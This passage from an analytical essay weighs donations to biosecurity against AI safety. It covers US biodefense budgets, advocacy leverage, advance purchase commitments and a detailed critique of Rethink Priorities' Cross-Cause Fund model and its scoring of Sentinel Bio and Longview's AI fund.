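| Project BioShield | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |

The request for 2027 largely repeats one that Congress has already refused. For 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting BARDA by $361 million, more than a third, but Congress raised its funding by $35 million. Congress also rejected much larger cuts elsewhere. According to ASPPH, an association of public health schools, Congress provided $9.1 billion for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), compared with the $4.3 billion the administration requested, and $47.2 billion for the National Institutes of Health, compared with a request of $27.9 billion.

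The new request would take $396 million from BARDA's budget line, but about $105 million of that is salaries that would move to another line, so the real cut is about $291 million, or 28%. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would instead add $105 million for developing and buying countermeasures. R&D World reports that the same bill would take $237 million from hospital preparedness and leave ASPR as a whole with $44 million less. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own health bill on 16 November. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that current funding runs out on 11 December and expects a short extension into early 2027, so nobody yet knows what BARDA will get.

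Other governments spend less, but still far more than philanthropists. Britain's 2023 Biological Security Strategy put government spending on biosecurity at about £1.5 billion a year. The European Union set aside €6 billion for its health emergency authority, HERA, from 2022 to 2027. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international vaccine fund that gets most of its money from governments, planned to spend $3.5 billion from 2022 to 2026. These figures partly overlap, because Britain and the EU both pay into CEPI.

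Governments spend far less on AI safety than on biodefense. Britain started what is now its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023, and Congress allowed the American equivalent up to $10 million in 2024. Shulman and Thornley mention a further $20 million in research grants from the National Science Foundation. Even if governments now spend $200 million a year on AI safety, which is a guess, philanthropists spend about nine times as much.

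### How much of the money is for the worst pandemics?

Cotra's case for moving from AI safety to biosecurity depends on biosecurity being neglected, so it would fail if all this public money counted toward the biosecurity total. But public money reduces the need for donations only to the extent that it funds the same work, and spending on anthrax vaccine does little to make a respirator stockpile less urgent.

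The table uses the break-even test from the comparison of neglectedness to show how much this matters. It keeps Cotra's middle figures for the two risks and the $1.84 billion of philanthropy for AI safety, and varies the share of the American $6.7 billion that counts as the kind of biosecurity spending a donor would fund.

| Share of the $6.7 billion counted | Biosecurity total | AI spending ÷ biosecurity spending | How many times as tractable biosecurity must be to win |
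|---|---|---|---|
| None | $167 million | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1% | $234 million | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 4% | $435 million | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 10% | $837 million | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| All | $6.9 billion | 0.27 | 47 |

A donor who thinks biosecurity is three times as tractable as AI safety should prefer biosecurity only if less than about 4% of US government biodefense spending funds the same work the donor would fund. Including $200 million of public spending on AI safety would lower the figures in the last column by only about a tenth.

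The budgets support very different estimates of how much government money goes toward unidentified or engineered pathogens, depending on what is counted. In its operating plan for the year, ASPR (2026) sets aside $10 million, or 0.15% of the $6.7 billion, for countermeasures against "Disease X", a name for a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. But the agencies estimate that about 65% of their five-year funding needs are for emerging infectious diseases and products that work against many threats. That category includes broad-spectrum antivirals, tests based on genetic sequencing and faster ways to make vaccines, all of which could help against an engineered pathogen. It also includes pandemic influenza, the largest single item in the plan.

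The names of budget lines can mislead too. The 2027 request would raise funding for a line called "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" from $10 million to $327 million. ASPR describes the increase as a way to bring production of drug ingredients, antibiotics and intravenous fluids back to the United States. This might help in a severe pandemic, but it would mainly protect the supply of ordinary medicines.

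Shulman and Thornley judge that much American biosecurity spending is poorly suited to the most extreme threats, which fits these details. How much of that spending a donor should count depends on what the donor wants to fund. A donor interested in new vaccine platforms should count a good part of it, because BARDA already spends hundreds of millions of dollars in that field, while one who wants to turn bedrooms into clean rooms can ignore nearly all of it.

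### If the government would have paid anyway

When a donor displaces government money, the main effect is often that the purchase happens sooner. If a health ministry would have bought the same equipment a few years later, the donation's only benefit is having the equipment during those years.

The optimistic version of the respirator stockpile costs $300 million. If nobody else would ever buy it, it removes about 0.6 basis points of risk over 20 years, at $480 million per basis point. If the government would have had an identical stockpile in place five years after the donor's, the donor gets credit for only a quarter of the protection, and the cost rises to $1.9 billion per basis point.

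The government also keeps $300 million that it can spend on something else. If that spending does a twentieth as much good per dollar as the stockpile would have done over its full life, the donor's price falls to $1.6 billion. If the government spends the money on something that doesn't affect catastrophic risk, the price stays at $1.9 billion.

Few donors can know what a ministry will do in five years, but the public record gives some guidance. Biosecurity groups have already asked the American government to add reusable respirators to its stockpile, so a later public purchase is at least plausible. No comparable public programme exists for improvised clean rooms. ASPR says that appropriations have never met all the needs its planners identify, which suggests that officials can agree a product is worth having and still not buy it.

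### Getting governments to spend

A donor can also try to change what the government does. If a $5 million advocacy campaign has a 10% chance of moving $1 billion of public money, it moves $100 million in expectation, or $20 for each dollar the donor spends. The campaign then does as much good as direct grants if a public dollar is a twentieth as effective as the donor's:

**value of advocacy ÷ value of direct grants = (chance of success × public money moved ÷ cost of campaign) × relative effectiveness of a public dollar**

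Advocacy does twice as much good as direct grants if public dollars are a tenth as effective as dollars spent on direct grants, but only a fifth as much if they are a hundredth as effective.

The 10% chance needs more scrutiny than it usually gets. A billion dollars is roughly BARDA's whole core budget for a year, and in 2026 Congress changed that budget by $35 million. But a lasting increase of $100 million a year would add up to $1 billion over a decade, and the House bill proposes an increase of about that size for countermeasures. The Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry coalition, has asked for $1.4 billion for BARDA in 2027, and Congress has supported these programmes for years, so a new campaign should count only the part of any increase that it caused, which may be a small part of the total.

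Redirecting money that governments already spend may be easier than raising budgets. A $5 million campaign with a 5% chance of getting stockpile managers to buy $300 million of respirators moves $15 million in expectation, or $3 per dollar spent. That ratio is much lower than 20 to 1, but here the government buys exactly what the donor would have bought, so the campaign could do up to three times as much good as buying respirators directly. The donor has to subtract the value of whatever the managers would otherwise have bought, which might be an antibiotic that saves lives in a smaller emergency.

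Leverage also changes the comparison with AI safety, because public health money would rarely have gone to AI safety instead. A foundation that buys respirators itself could have spent all of that money on AI grants. If it spends $5 million persuading a government to buy them, it gives up only $5 million in AI grants. AI safety funders can use leverage too, since public budgets for AI safety are so small that a modest sum would double them, and a law can make AI companies pay for testing without any public appropriation. Biosecurity has the advantage of existing agencies with procurement staff and large budgets to redirect.

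### When governments cut their budgets

With diminishing returns, a cut in public spending should make private money more valuable, though the effect can be modest. If 4% of the American biodefense budget does the same job as philanthropy, cutting that part by 28% lowers the biosecurity total from about $435 million to $360 million, and the next dollar does about a fifth more good.

Some cuts create far better opportunities than that. Say a government has put $90 million into a broad-spectrum antiviral and cancels it when $10 million of work remains. A donor who pays the $10 million gets the result of a $100 million project. The health department made cancellations like this in 2025, when it ended nearly $500 million of BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can redesign quickly for a new virus. It did so even though Congress had not cut BARDA's budget.

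Finishing a product is of little use if nobody buys it. ASPR expects to help move up to eleven more products from BioShield to the stockpile by 2029. It warns that without more money, products with no commercial market may be lost, along with what the government spent developing them. Stockpiled medicines also expire, so a donor who replaces government funding may have to pay every few years instead of once.

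The same cut can take away most of the value of a different kind of grant. Suppose a foundation pays $5 million to test a new way of detecting pathogens. The method has a 40% chance of working, and if it works, there is a 50% chance that a public agency will spend $200 million to expand it across the country. The grant therefore leads to $40 million of public spending in expectation. If the agency loses its budget and the chance of expansion falls to 5%, that drops to $4 million, even though the pilot costs the same and may work just as well.

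A donor therefore has to ask whether the missing public money would have paid for the same work as the donation or for work the donation depends on. Respirators bought by a donor are still useful after a ministry closes its preparedness office, as long as someone can distribute them. A pilot project or a training scheme for officials may not survive the closure. Ending the federal Hospital Preparedness Program, which gives states $240 million a year, as has been proposed, would similarly weaken the hospitals that are supposed to use new equipment and drugs.

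Reacting to a proposed cut can also be a mistake. A foundation that replaced the $361 million in early 2026 would have replaced money that was never cut. Private replacement funding may also encourage cuts if officials learn that someone else will pay. Donors can reduce that risk by funding a team or a production line for a few months while Congress decides, instead of taking over the programme.

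### What if there is little time?

Public money is slow. Congress has not settled the 2027 budget, although the fiscal year began in October 2026. A campaign that starts now might affect the 2028 or 2029 budget, and then an agency has to write contracts and wait for delivery. A reasonable assumption is five years from the start of a campaign to equipment in a warehouse, compared with one year if the donor orders it directly.

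If the AI transition were certain to come in year 5, only the donor's own order would arrive in time. Similarly, if an advocate counts on $100 million a year for ten years but only three years of that money arrive in time, the campaign moves $300 million instead of $1 billion. Public dollars then have to be a sixth as effective as the donor's, instead of a twentieth.

The delay matters much less if the date is uncertain. Averaged over the dates used earlier for Greenblatt's forecast, equipment that arrives in one year gives 7.75 years of protection and equipment that arrives in five gives 6.25. Advocacy then beats buying directly if it delivers more than 1.24 times as much equipment per dollar. Replacing Greenblatt's later dates with year 10 raises that threshold to 2 times. A campaign expected to move $20 for each dollar spent would easily exceed the higher threshold, but one expected to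 move $1.50 would not.

So short timelines support direct purchases mainly for donors who are nearly sure that the transition will come soon, or who doubt that their advocacy works. Other donors can buy a small stock for the workers who matter most and campaign for the government to cover the rest. The clearest exceptions are projects that no official would approve without years of study, because public money for them may not arrive until after the danger has passed.

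Displacement, by contrast, matters more when timelines are long. If the government will have its own stockpile in year 6, a donor who can deliver one in year 1 adds five years of protection, whether the transition comes in year 6 or year 30. Long timelines therefore add little to the value of paying early for a project the government will eventually fund. A donor who expects the transition in year 6 can ignore displacement, because the government's stockpile would come too late to matter.

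### The cost-benefit case for more public money

Whether advocacy is worthwhile depends on what governments would get for the extra money. Shulman and Thornley make a case for more spending that does not rely on benefits to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, and his 5% estimate for full-scale nuclear war, to derive a 17% risk of such a catastrophe this century and about 1.85% over the next decade.

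Their package of measures against all three dangers would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They claim that it would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, and value this as follows:

1. If at least five of nine billion people die in a catastrophe, a cut of 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
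3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays everything now and the benefit comes in ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces the value to $646 billion.

The benefit is still 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, so the package's benefits exceed its cost even if the government counts only them. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. At that level, valuing each life at $11.8 million and using a 3% discount rate, the benefit is over $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

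The weakest point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and say the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence. A reader who thinks the reduction is 0.01 percentage points should reject the package on the cautious assumptions, because the benefit would be about $65 billion, less than its cost.

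Combining the three dangers also hides large differences between them. The measures that Shulman and Thornley price would cost about $320 billion, of which about $300 billion is for biosecurity, $10 billion for nuclear risk and $10 billion for AI. A network to look for new pathogens in water across the United States accounts for $122 billion of the biosecurity money. With the cautious values, the biosecurity part has to reduce risk by 0.046 percentage points to pay for itself, which is about 15% of the decade's risk from engineered pandemics by Ord's figures. The AI part needs to remove only 0.15% of the decade's AI risk. Their argument therefore supports public spending on AI safety at least as strongly as it supports biodefense.

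Shulman and Thornley's second argument for the biosecurity measures does not depend on a catastrophe of that size. One estimate puts the cost of Covid to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, while the measures cost about $30 billion a year. If pandemics like Covid happen once a century, that reduction means preventing a fifth of them, which they think is easily achievable. The benefit is only slightly larger than the cost, and the once-a-century rate is based on very few events, but this argument relies much less on speculation about extinction.

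*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2022) uses the historical record of pandemics to estimate the value of building vaccine factories in advance. It proposes spending $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterwards, so that the world could vaccinate 70% of its population within six months of a new virus appearing. It estimates a net benefit of more than $400 billion.

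The benefit comes from speed. In an emergency, companies need months to build factories and find scarce materials, and people die in the meantime. Existing factories remove that delay, but they only help if scientists find a vaccine that works, and an attacker might choose a pathogen for which they can't. Staff and equipment also have to stay ready through decades without a pandemic. The study is therefore a good argument for preparing for natural pandemics, but weak evidence about the engineered ones that contribute most to existential risk.

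Neither calculation makes biodefense cheap by a donor's standards. If Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points, it costs $40 billion per basis point (0.01 percentage points), twice Cotra's figure for the last dollar. At their preferred estimate of 0.5 points, it costs $8 billion per basis point. Both prices would be higher on the scale used here, because humanity would recover from some catastrophes that kill five billion people. A foundation should not pay these prices itself. But if a campaign moved $20 of public money for each dollar donated, the donor's own cost per basis point would fall to $2 billion or $400 million. Denkenberger's median for AI safety is $250 million, so biodefense isn't clearly the better choice even at $400 million.

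Governments don't always act on a favourable ratio, partly because politicians gain little from preventing disasters. Shulman and Thornley note that American funding to prevent future pandemics has hardly grown since Covid. An early version of President Biden's main spending bill contained $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention, but Congress dropped it from the final law. The official American estimate of what is needed is $53.5 billion over the next three years, against about $20 billion if funding stays flat, but it deliberately leaves out competing priorities. (The flat figure continues the cuts proposed for 2026. Using what Congress actually gave BARDA, BioShield, influenza work and the stockpile would narrow the gap by about $2 billion.) Prashant Yadav, an expert on medical supply chains at the Council on Foreign Relations, says in CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big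 funding bump* that the document lacks a coherent plan for choosing what to fund if Congress provides less.

Shulman and Thornley also think advocates should ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis or citizens' own moral commitments can justify, because voters would not accept large sacrifices for distant generations. Bunkers from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation would save few of the people alive today. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year for them, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year, but someone would probably have to persuade the public first. This suggests that governments should pay for detection and vaccines that help in any pandemic, while donors fund protection against the rare cases that only matter much if one cares about the far future.

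### Companies that depend on governments

Private investors have also begun to invest in biodefense. Valthos, which makes software for responding to biological threats, raised $30 million. Red Queen Bio raised $15 million to design treatments for engineered pathogens, and Aclid raised $4 million for software that screens DNA orders. The total equals nearly a third of the year's known philanthropy for biosecurity.

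These companies have few possible customers. Hospitals and households rarely buy protection against a disease that doesn't exist, so most sales will have to come from agencies such as BARDA or the armed forces. Aclid can sell to DNA manufacturers, but how much they spend on screening depends partly on whether the law requires it. Investors may be betting that an attack or a pandemic will suddenly make governments want these products.

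One risk is that the next surge in biodefense spending might go largely to whatever pathogen had just caused alarm, as much of the last big surge did. After the anthrax letters of 2001, American biodefense funding rose from about $700 million to $4 billion in a year and reached nearly $8 billion in 2005, with much of it going to anthrax. A congressional investigation in 2021 found that one company's anthrax vaccine had taken up nearly half of the Strategic National Stockpile's budget for a decade.

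Companies underinvest even when everyone can see the need. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo et al., 2021) estimated that a course of Covid vaccine was worth over $5,800 to the world, while governments were paying manufacturers $6 to $40. A company that expects to collect so little of the benefit will build far fewer factories than the world would want.

A purchase commitment can narrow that gap. A buyer promises in advance to pay for a product if it meets a published standard, and pays nothing if no one makes it. For example, suppose a company needs $40 million to build a factory for reusable respirators, and the first batch costs almost nothing to make once the factory exists. The company would earn $100 million if the government placed an order, but thinks there is only a 25% chance of that, so it expects $25 million and doesn't build. A foundation then promises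 to buy $24 million worth if the government does not order and the respirators meet the standard. The foundation expects to pay $18 million, which raises the company's expected revenue to $43 million, so the company builds the factory. If the foundation does have to pay, it gets respirators to hand out.

The promise works only if companies believe it, and governments struggle to make it believable because legislatures decide budgets year by year. Congress tried to solve this in 2004, when it created Project BioShield with $5.6 billion for purchases over ten years, but it later went back to yearly funding. According to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026), the Senate's foreign aid bill would make money for CEPI available for only one year, while most other global health programmes would have two. A foundation can commit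 money for longer by putting it in a separate account, but it then can't use that money for anything else.

The buyer also has to choose the right standard, since one written for a particular disease would repeat the mistake made with anthrax. For a respirator, the standard can specify how well it filters, how many faces it fits and how long it lasts in storage. A laboratory can test all of these before anyone knows what the next pathogen will be. For a vaccine against an unknown virus, the buyer would have to promise to pay for something like how quickly a factory can switch products, which is harder to verify before an emergency.

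## What happens when both causes go through the same model?

The estimates for biodefense and AI safety come from different people, who made different assumptions about the size of the future, the chance of doing harm and the money each field had already spent. The costs per basis point may therefore differ partly because of the methods used to calculate them. Rethink Priorities, the research group where Duffy works, has tried to avoid this problem by putting both causes through one model.

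### The 2023 forerunner

Rethink Priorities released its first cross-cause model in 2023. It covered global health, animal welfare and existential risk, and measured every project in years of healthy life saved per $1,000. Users entered a range of values for each uncertain input. The software drew inputs at random from these ranges, as in Denkenberger's model, and ran the calculation 150,000 times.

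In each run of the model, a project to reduce existential risk could prevent a catastrophe, make no difference, or cause one that would not otherwise have happened. The default settings gave AI projects a meaningful chance of causing a catastrophe. Users could enter different yearly extinction risks for successive eras.

By default, the model counted only the next thousand years. When users extended it to include the possibility that humanity settles other star systems, a few runs with enormous futures determined the average. For projects that reduce existential risk, the average could be positive in one set of 150,000 runs and negative in the next, and it stabilized only after billions of runs.

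The researchers warned that the model could not support definitive comparisons and noted that it drew each input independently. If projects were most likely to backfire in the same worlds where humanity would have spread quickly through space, their expected value could be hugely negative. Hardly anyone has studied whether such links exist.

### From simulations to a budget

Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund in May and uses its newer model to divide the fund's donations among eight other funds. Sentinel Bio is the only one for biosecurity, and Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund is the only one for AI safety. The comparison between the two causes is therefore between two grantmakers, and another AI safety funder might score quite differently. A companion website, the Donor Compass, lets people run the model with their own moral views.

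The researchers first simulate what each fund achieves. For the funds that work on catastrophic risks, they estimate the life-years saved in each of six periods, from the next five years to everything more than 500 years away. Duffy explained in the comments on the Rethink Priorities launch post that these simulations mostly assume a "time of perils" followed by safety, so a grant that lowers risk for a few decades can be counted as saving a vast number of future life-years. Duffy called this assumption a weakness because risk might never fall.

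A worldview then turns the simulated results into a single score. It sets how much a year of human life counts compared with a year of disability avoided, a doubled income or a year of animal suffering. It also sets how much each period counts and how to treat unlikely outcomes. For a fund with one kind of effect, the score is:

**score = moral weight × sum over the six periods of (effect × weight for that period)**

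The model allocates the budget $2 million at a time. After each step, it lowers the score of any fund that just received money, to account for diminishing returns, and compares the funds again.

At launch, Rethink Priorities used 14 worldviews and gave each a credence, the probability that it is the right one to act on. Five of them, with a combined credence of 30%, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years in the future.

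The result was a recommended split for a budget of $200 million, with 46% for animal welfare. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round of grants used this split to divide a little over $700,000, which is about 0.35% of that budget. Some funds become the best buy only after others have received tens of millions of dollars, so the right split for $200 million may not be right for the first million. Rethink Priorities replies that each gift is part of a "megadonor". The scores are a better guide than the split for a donor who doubts that the fund will ever raise $200 million.

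The model has changed a good deal since the launch. The table compares the launch version with the one in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*.

| | At launch | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on other causes | One discount per worldview, applied to every fund outside AI | A separate multiplier for each fund |
| Extinction caused by AI | Part of the discount | Modelled separately |
| Effects in later periods | One weight per period | One factor for effects that fade, another for not knowing whether they are good or bad |
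| Unlikely outcomes | One risk profile per worldview | Separate settings for risk aversion and for distrust of extreme results |
| Rules for combining worldviews | Nine | Six |

### The published example

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* works through an example that uses data from 31 March 2026 and the earlier version of the method. The example's worldview gives moral weight only to humans and is risk-neutral, so it uses plain expected value. It gives full weight to the next five years, less to each later period, and a weight of 0.1 to everything after 500 years.

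In a worked example, GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 life-years in the first five years, 910 in the next five, 325 in the ten after that and 65 more by year 100. The weighted sum is about 12,900, and benefits to health and income raise the total to 20,024. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer* lists each fund's impact per $1 million. If the example uses the same unit, the fund saves a life-year for about $77, before counting the health and income benefits. That is close to the $100 that Thorstad uses for the best global health charities.

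The scores for the catastrophic risk funds are vastly larger because they include future generations:

| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Score when the best outcomes count for less |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10<sup>31</sup> | −5.18 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10<sup>31</sup> | −5.21 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10<sup>30</sup> | −2.71 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
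| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

With the risk-neutral scores, Sentinel Bio gets all of a $10 million budget. With a $100 million budget, Sentinel Bio gets $60 million and the nuclear fund gets $40 million. The AI fund gets nothing in either case, or in any of the walkthrough's five other allocations.

If Sentinel Bio removed one microdoom for every $10 million, its score would imply a future of about 10<sup>39</sup> life-years, whereas Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed 10<sup>16</sup>. But the size of the future doesn't affect the ratio between the two funds' scores, as long as surviving either danger leads to the same future. In that case, the tenfold gap means that a dollar to Sentinel Bio removes ten times as much existential risk, after subtracting any harm, as a dollar to the AI fund.

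That lead is much bigger than the one from the break-even test. In that test, which used Cotra's middle figures for the two risks and the known philanthropic spending for 2026, biosecurity had to be only 1.1 times as tractable as AI safety to be the better use of the next dollar. It would have to be about 11 times as tractable to be ten times better.

The nuclear score is also suspicious. It is within 1% of Sentinel Bio's under both attitudes to risk, although pandemics and nuclear wars are very different dangers. Independent evidence about each would be unlikely to produce such similar scores, so the two scores probably rest on many of the same assumptions.

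### Why does the AI fund score so low?

The walkthrough doesn't explain the gap, but the way the scores in the right-hand column are calculated is a strong clue. They come from an "upside-skeptical" profile, which gives less weight to a fund's best simulated results. Results up to the 97.5th percentile count in full. Above that, the weight falls quickly, to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th.

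This can give a negative score to a project with positive expected value. Suppose a project prevents a catastrophe in 2% of simulations, causes an equally bad one in 1%, and does nothing in the rest. Its expected value is positive because it is twice as likely to help as to harm. But the successes are all in the top 2% of results, which are weighted so low that together the successes count as only about 0.07%. The harm still counts as 1%, so the score is negative. Rethink Priorities says a negative score means that the most likely outcome is slightly harmful, but here the most likely outcome by far is no effect.

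The two columns let us estimate where each fund's expected value comes from. In units of 10<sup>30</sup>, the AI fund's best results contribute about +27.6 and everything else about −26.5, which leaves 1.1. Sentinel Bio's best results contribute about +11.7 and everything else about −0.5, which leaves 11.2.

So the model doesn't treat AI safety as a field where little good is possible. The AI fund's best results are worth more than twice as much as Sentinel Bio's. Its score is low because the simulations in which it does harm cancel about 96% of that good. This fits with the 2023 model, where AI projects had a meaningful chance of backfiring by default. It also makes the tenfold gap very sensitive to the assumed amount of harm:

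| Net harm assumed for the AI fund | AI score (10<sup>30</sup>) | Compared with Sentinel Bio's 11.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% more than published | −0.2 | AI does more harm than good |
| As published | 1.1 | Biosecurity 10 times better |
| 10% less | 3.8 | Biosecurity 3 times better |
| 38% less | 11.2 | Equal |
| Half | 14.4 | AI 1.3 times better |
| None | 27.6 | AI 2.5 times better |

Nobody can currently estimate the harm from AI safety grants to within 38%, let alone 5%. Denkenberger's model left out this harm, though its cost estimate for AI safety would have risen tenfold if 45% of grants did harm. Rethink Priorities' figures imply a slightly worse ratio, about 49 units of harm for every 51 units of good.

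A balance this close also makes the score sensitive to chance. Suppose the AI fund prevents a catastrophe in 1% of simulations and causes one in 0.96%. In 100,000 runs, that is about 1,000 catastrophes prevented and 960 caused, a difference of 40. Chance typically changes that difference by about 44, so nearly one set of runs in five would show the fund doing more harm than good. A million runs would be enough to get the sign right in this example, but in the real model, variation in the size of the future adds more noise. In 2023, the researchers needed billions of runs. Their latest documentation mentions thousands to millions for each fund, though the newer simulations may be less noisy.

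If the AI fund loses the comparison mainly because it might do harm, a donor who can find AI safety work that is much less likely to backfire may have a better option than either fund. Research that might also make AI more capable would be a poor candidate. Checking companies' safety claims might be a better one, if it doesn't lead officials to trust an unsafe system.

### Combining worldviews

Most donors are unsure how much to distrust extreme results. In the walkthrough, a donor with $10 million to give puts 80% credence on the upside-skeptical view and 20% on the risk-neutral one. Under one rule, the donor splits the money in proportion to those credences and gives each share to the recipient that ranks highest under that view, so $8 million goes to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio.

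Another rule, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, multiplies each view's score by the credence given to that view and adds the results. Under this rule, all $10 million goes to Sentinel Bio because its possible gain under the risk-neutral view is about 22 times its loss under the skeptical view. Rethink Priorities attributes the result to the risk-neutral view's astronomical scores overwhelming the skeptical view's scores, which it puts at around 10<sup>4</sup>. But only GiveWell's score is that small under the skeptical view. The catastrophic risk funds' scores under that view are also astronomical, but negative.

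In the same calculation, Sentinel Bio has a positive combined score as long as the risk-neutral view has more than about 4% of the credence, while the AI fund needs more than 96%. Under this rule, a donor with even a 5% credence in the upside-skeptical view would give nothing to AI and everything to biosecurity.

Rethink Priorities divides its credence among several rules for combining worldviews and favours those based on bargaining. Nash bargaining, for example, picks the split that maximises the product of the worldviews' gains, so a worldview can't dominate the budget just because its value estimates are large. Such rules help to spread money across global health, animals and catastrophic risks, but they do little for the AI fund if it ranks first under hardly any worldview.

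### The 40% discount

At launch, the model also reduced the score of every fund outside AI by 40%, including Sentinel Bio's. Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, said he chose this figure using his own judgement after informally asking several people who work on AI or on choosing between causes, including some at AI companies. He called it an approximation and said he would like to replace it with formal surveys or a structured panel of experts.

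The discount also had two meanings. The launch post defined it as the probability of a near-term AI catastrophe that would cut short the benefits of other work. Davis said it covered anything AI might do to make other work less effective, such as solving the problem first. The same person could easily put the discount at 10% under the first definition and 60% under the second.

Yet the exact size of the discount had little effect on the split. Davis reported that raising it to 90% moved little extra money to AI and reduced the total for catastrophic risks, probably because the discount also applied to biosecurity and nuclear weapons. He attributed this to interactions between attitudes to risk, diminishing returns and the rules for combining worldviews.

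The published scores suggest two simpler reasons. In the risk-neutral worldview, Sentinel Bio's score is ten times the AI fund's, so it is still about six times as high after a 40% discount, and even a 90% discount only makes the two equal. In the upside-skeptical worldview, the AI fund's score is negative, meaning it is expected to do harm, so no discount on other causes can justify funding it. A 90% discount lowers GiveWell's score from 19,796 to about 1,980, which is still positive.

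This finding doesn't show that AI timelines are unimportant, because the discount accounts only for their effect on the value of other causes. Short timelines might also change how much good or harm AI safety grants do. If they reduced the harm by 38%, the AI fund would be as cost-effective as Sentinel Bio without any discount.

A uniform discount also describes biosecurity poorly. Davis pointed out that some routes to an AI catastrophe involve a pathogen, so protective equipment may reduce AI risk too. He could imagine giving biosecurity and nuclear work their own discounts in a later version.

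The old discount amounted to multiplying everything by 0.6. The latest version gives each fund its own multiplier, which can be above 1 if AI makes the fund's work more valuable. According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, the effect of AI on each fund is now the same in every worldview. Reasonable multipliers for biodefense could be far apart, as the timeline calculations show. Moving from the expert panel's dates to Greenblatt's multiplied the value of a three-year project by about 0.44. If AI also tripled biological risk in the meantime, the multiplier would be about 1.3.

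A drawback of fixing the multipliers is that a worldview can no longer combine short timelines with one moral view and long timelines with another, so the model now treats disputed questions about AI as if each had a single best answer.

Users of the Donor Compass had trouble with the old discount too. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities launch post understood roughly what 0% and 100% meant on the AI risk slider but had no idea what 20% or 50% meant, and a colleague was also confused. The tool also didn't explain how the user's answers had led to the split it gave, which made the commenter less inclined to trust it.

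### What the makers and critics say

Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the model's division of extinction risk among AI, biology and nuclear weapons is uncertain, and warns that small changes can move a large part of the budget. Much of that division depends on whether AI-assisted pandemics count as AI risk or biological risk. In the earlier example with four routes to catastrophe, changing only that rule shifted the ratio of AI risk to biological risk by a factor of 2.25. If scores rise in proportion to risk, the same change could turn a tenfold lead for biosecurity into a lead of 4.5 or 23 times.

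The model also largely ignores how funders affect one another. Rethink Priorities tried to limit this problem by choosing funds that talk to other grantmakers in their fields, but it acknowledges that this doesn't cover funders outside those circles, which in biosecurity include governments that spend billions of dollars a year. If some grants would have been funded anyway, that alone could explain the whole gap only if other funders would have paid for about 90% of Sentinel Bio's grants and none of the AI fund's. But it could halve the gap if governments or foundations would have paid for half of Sentinel Bio's grants.

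Grantees can affect one another too. Rethink Priorities thinks this matters most in AI, where several groups lobby the same governments and a blunder by one could hurt the rest. The model also treats diminishing returns as a fall in effectiveness, so it can't distinguish a project that becomes less likely to succeed as it grows from one that becomes more likely to backfire. The AI fund's score depends heavily on harm, so this distinction could determine whether giving it another $10 million does any good.

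It is also unclear how much of the uncertainty in the inputs is reflected in the final scores. The methodology describes all inputs as probability distributions, but the FAQ describes most of them as single estimates. The FAQ's description may apply only to the moral weights and similar settings. Rethink Priorities lists sensitivity analysis among its safeguards against false confidence, but is still preparing the detailed analysis it promised at launch. Until that analysis is published, outsiders can't easily see which assumption matters most for AI or biosecurity.

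Nick Laing, a regular commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised a different concern. He had asked Claude to rank the researchers' interests based on their earlier work, and it found a strong leaning towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks. By his reading, half the team had previously argued for animal welfare work, and nobody had a special interest in global health. He thought this mattered because the model requires perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions.

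Davis replied that no organisation in effective altruism, including his own, is unbiased on this question, and that publishing the assumptions lets critics point to a particular number. He said Laing had not identified the main contributors, and that the project's leader had started out in global health research. He had also heard complaints of bias from people in all three areas. Laing still thought the team's makeup deserved scrutiny, since two excellent economists with different politics can reach opposite conclusions.

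Laing's point applies more to the 46% that went to animals than to the ranking of AI and biosecurity, because a general preference for catastrophic risk work would raise the scores of both AI and biosecurity. For the ranking, the important question is who chose the probability that an AI grant backfires, and why. Longview has given money to Rethink Priorities, but that would give Rethink Priorities a reason to favour Longview's AI fund, which came far behind Sentinel Bio.

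Both men wanted other groups to build similar models. A second team that chose its own inputs could show how much of the gap depends on one group's judgement. Nobody has done this yet, and according to Rethink Priorities, only 2% of effective altruism's priority-setting effort in 2025 went to comparing causes.

### How much should a tenfold gap count?

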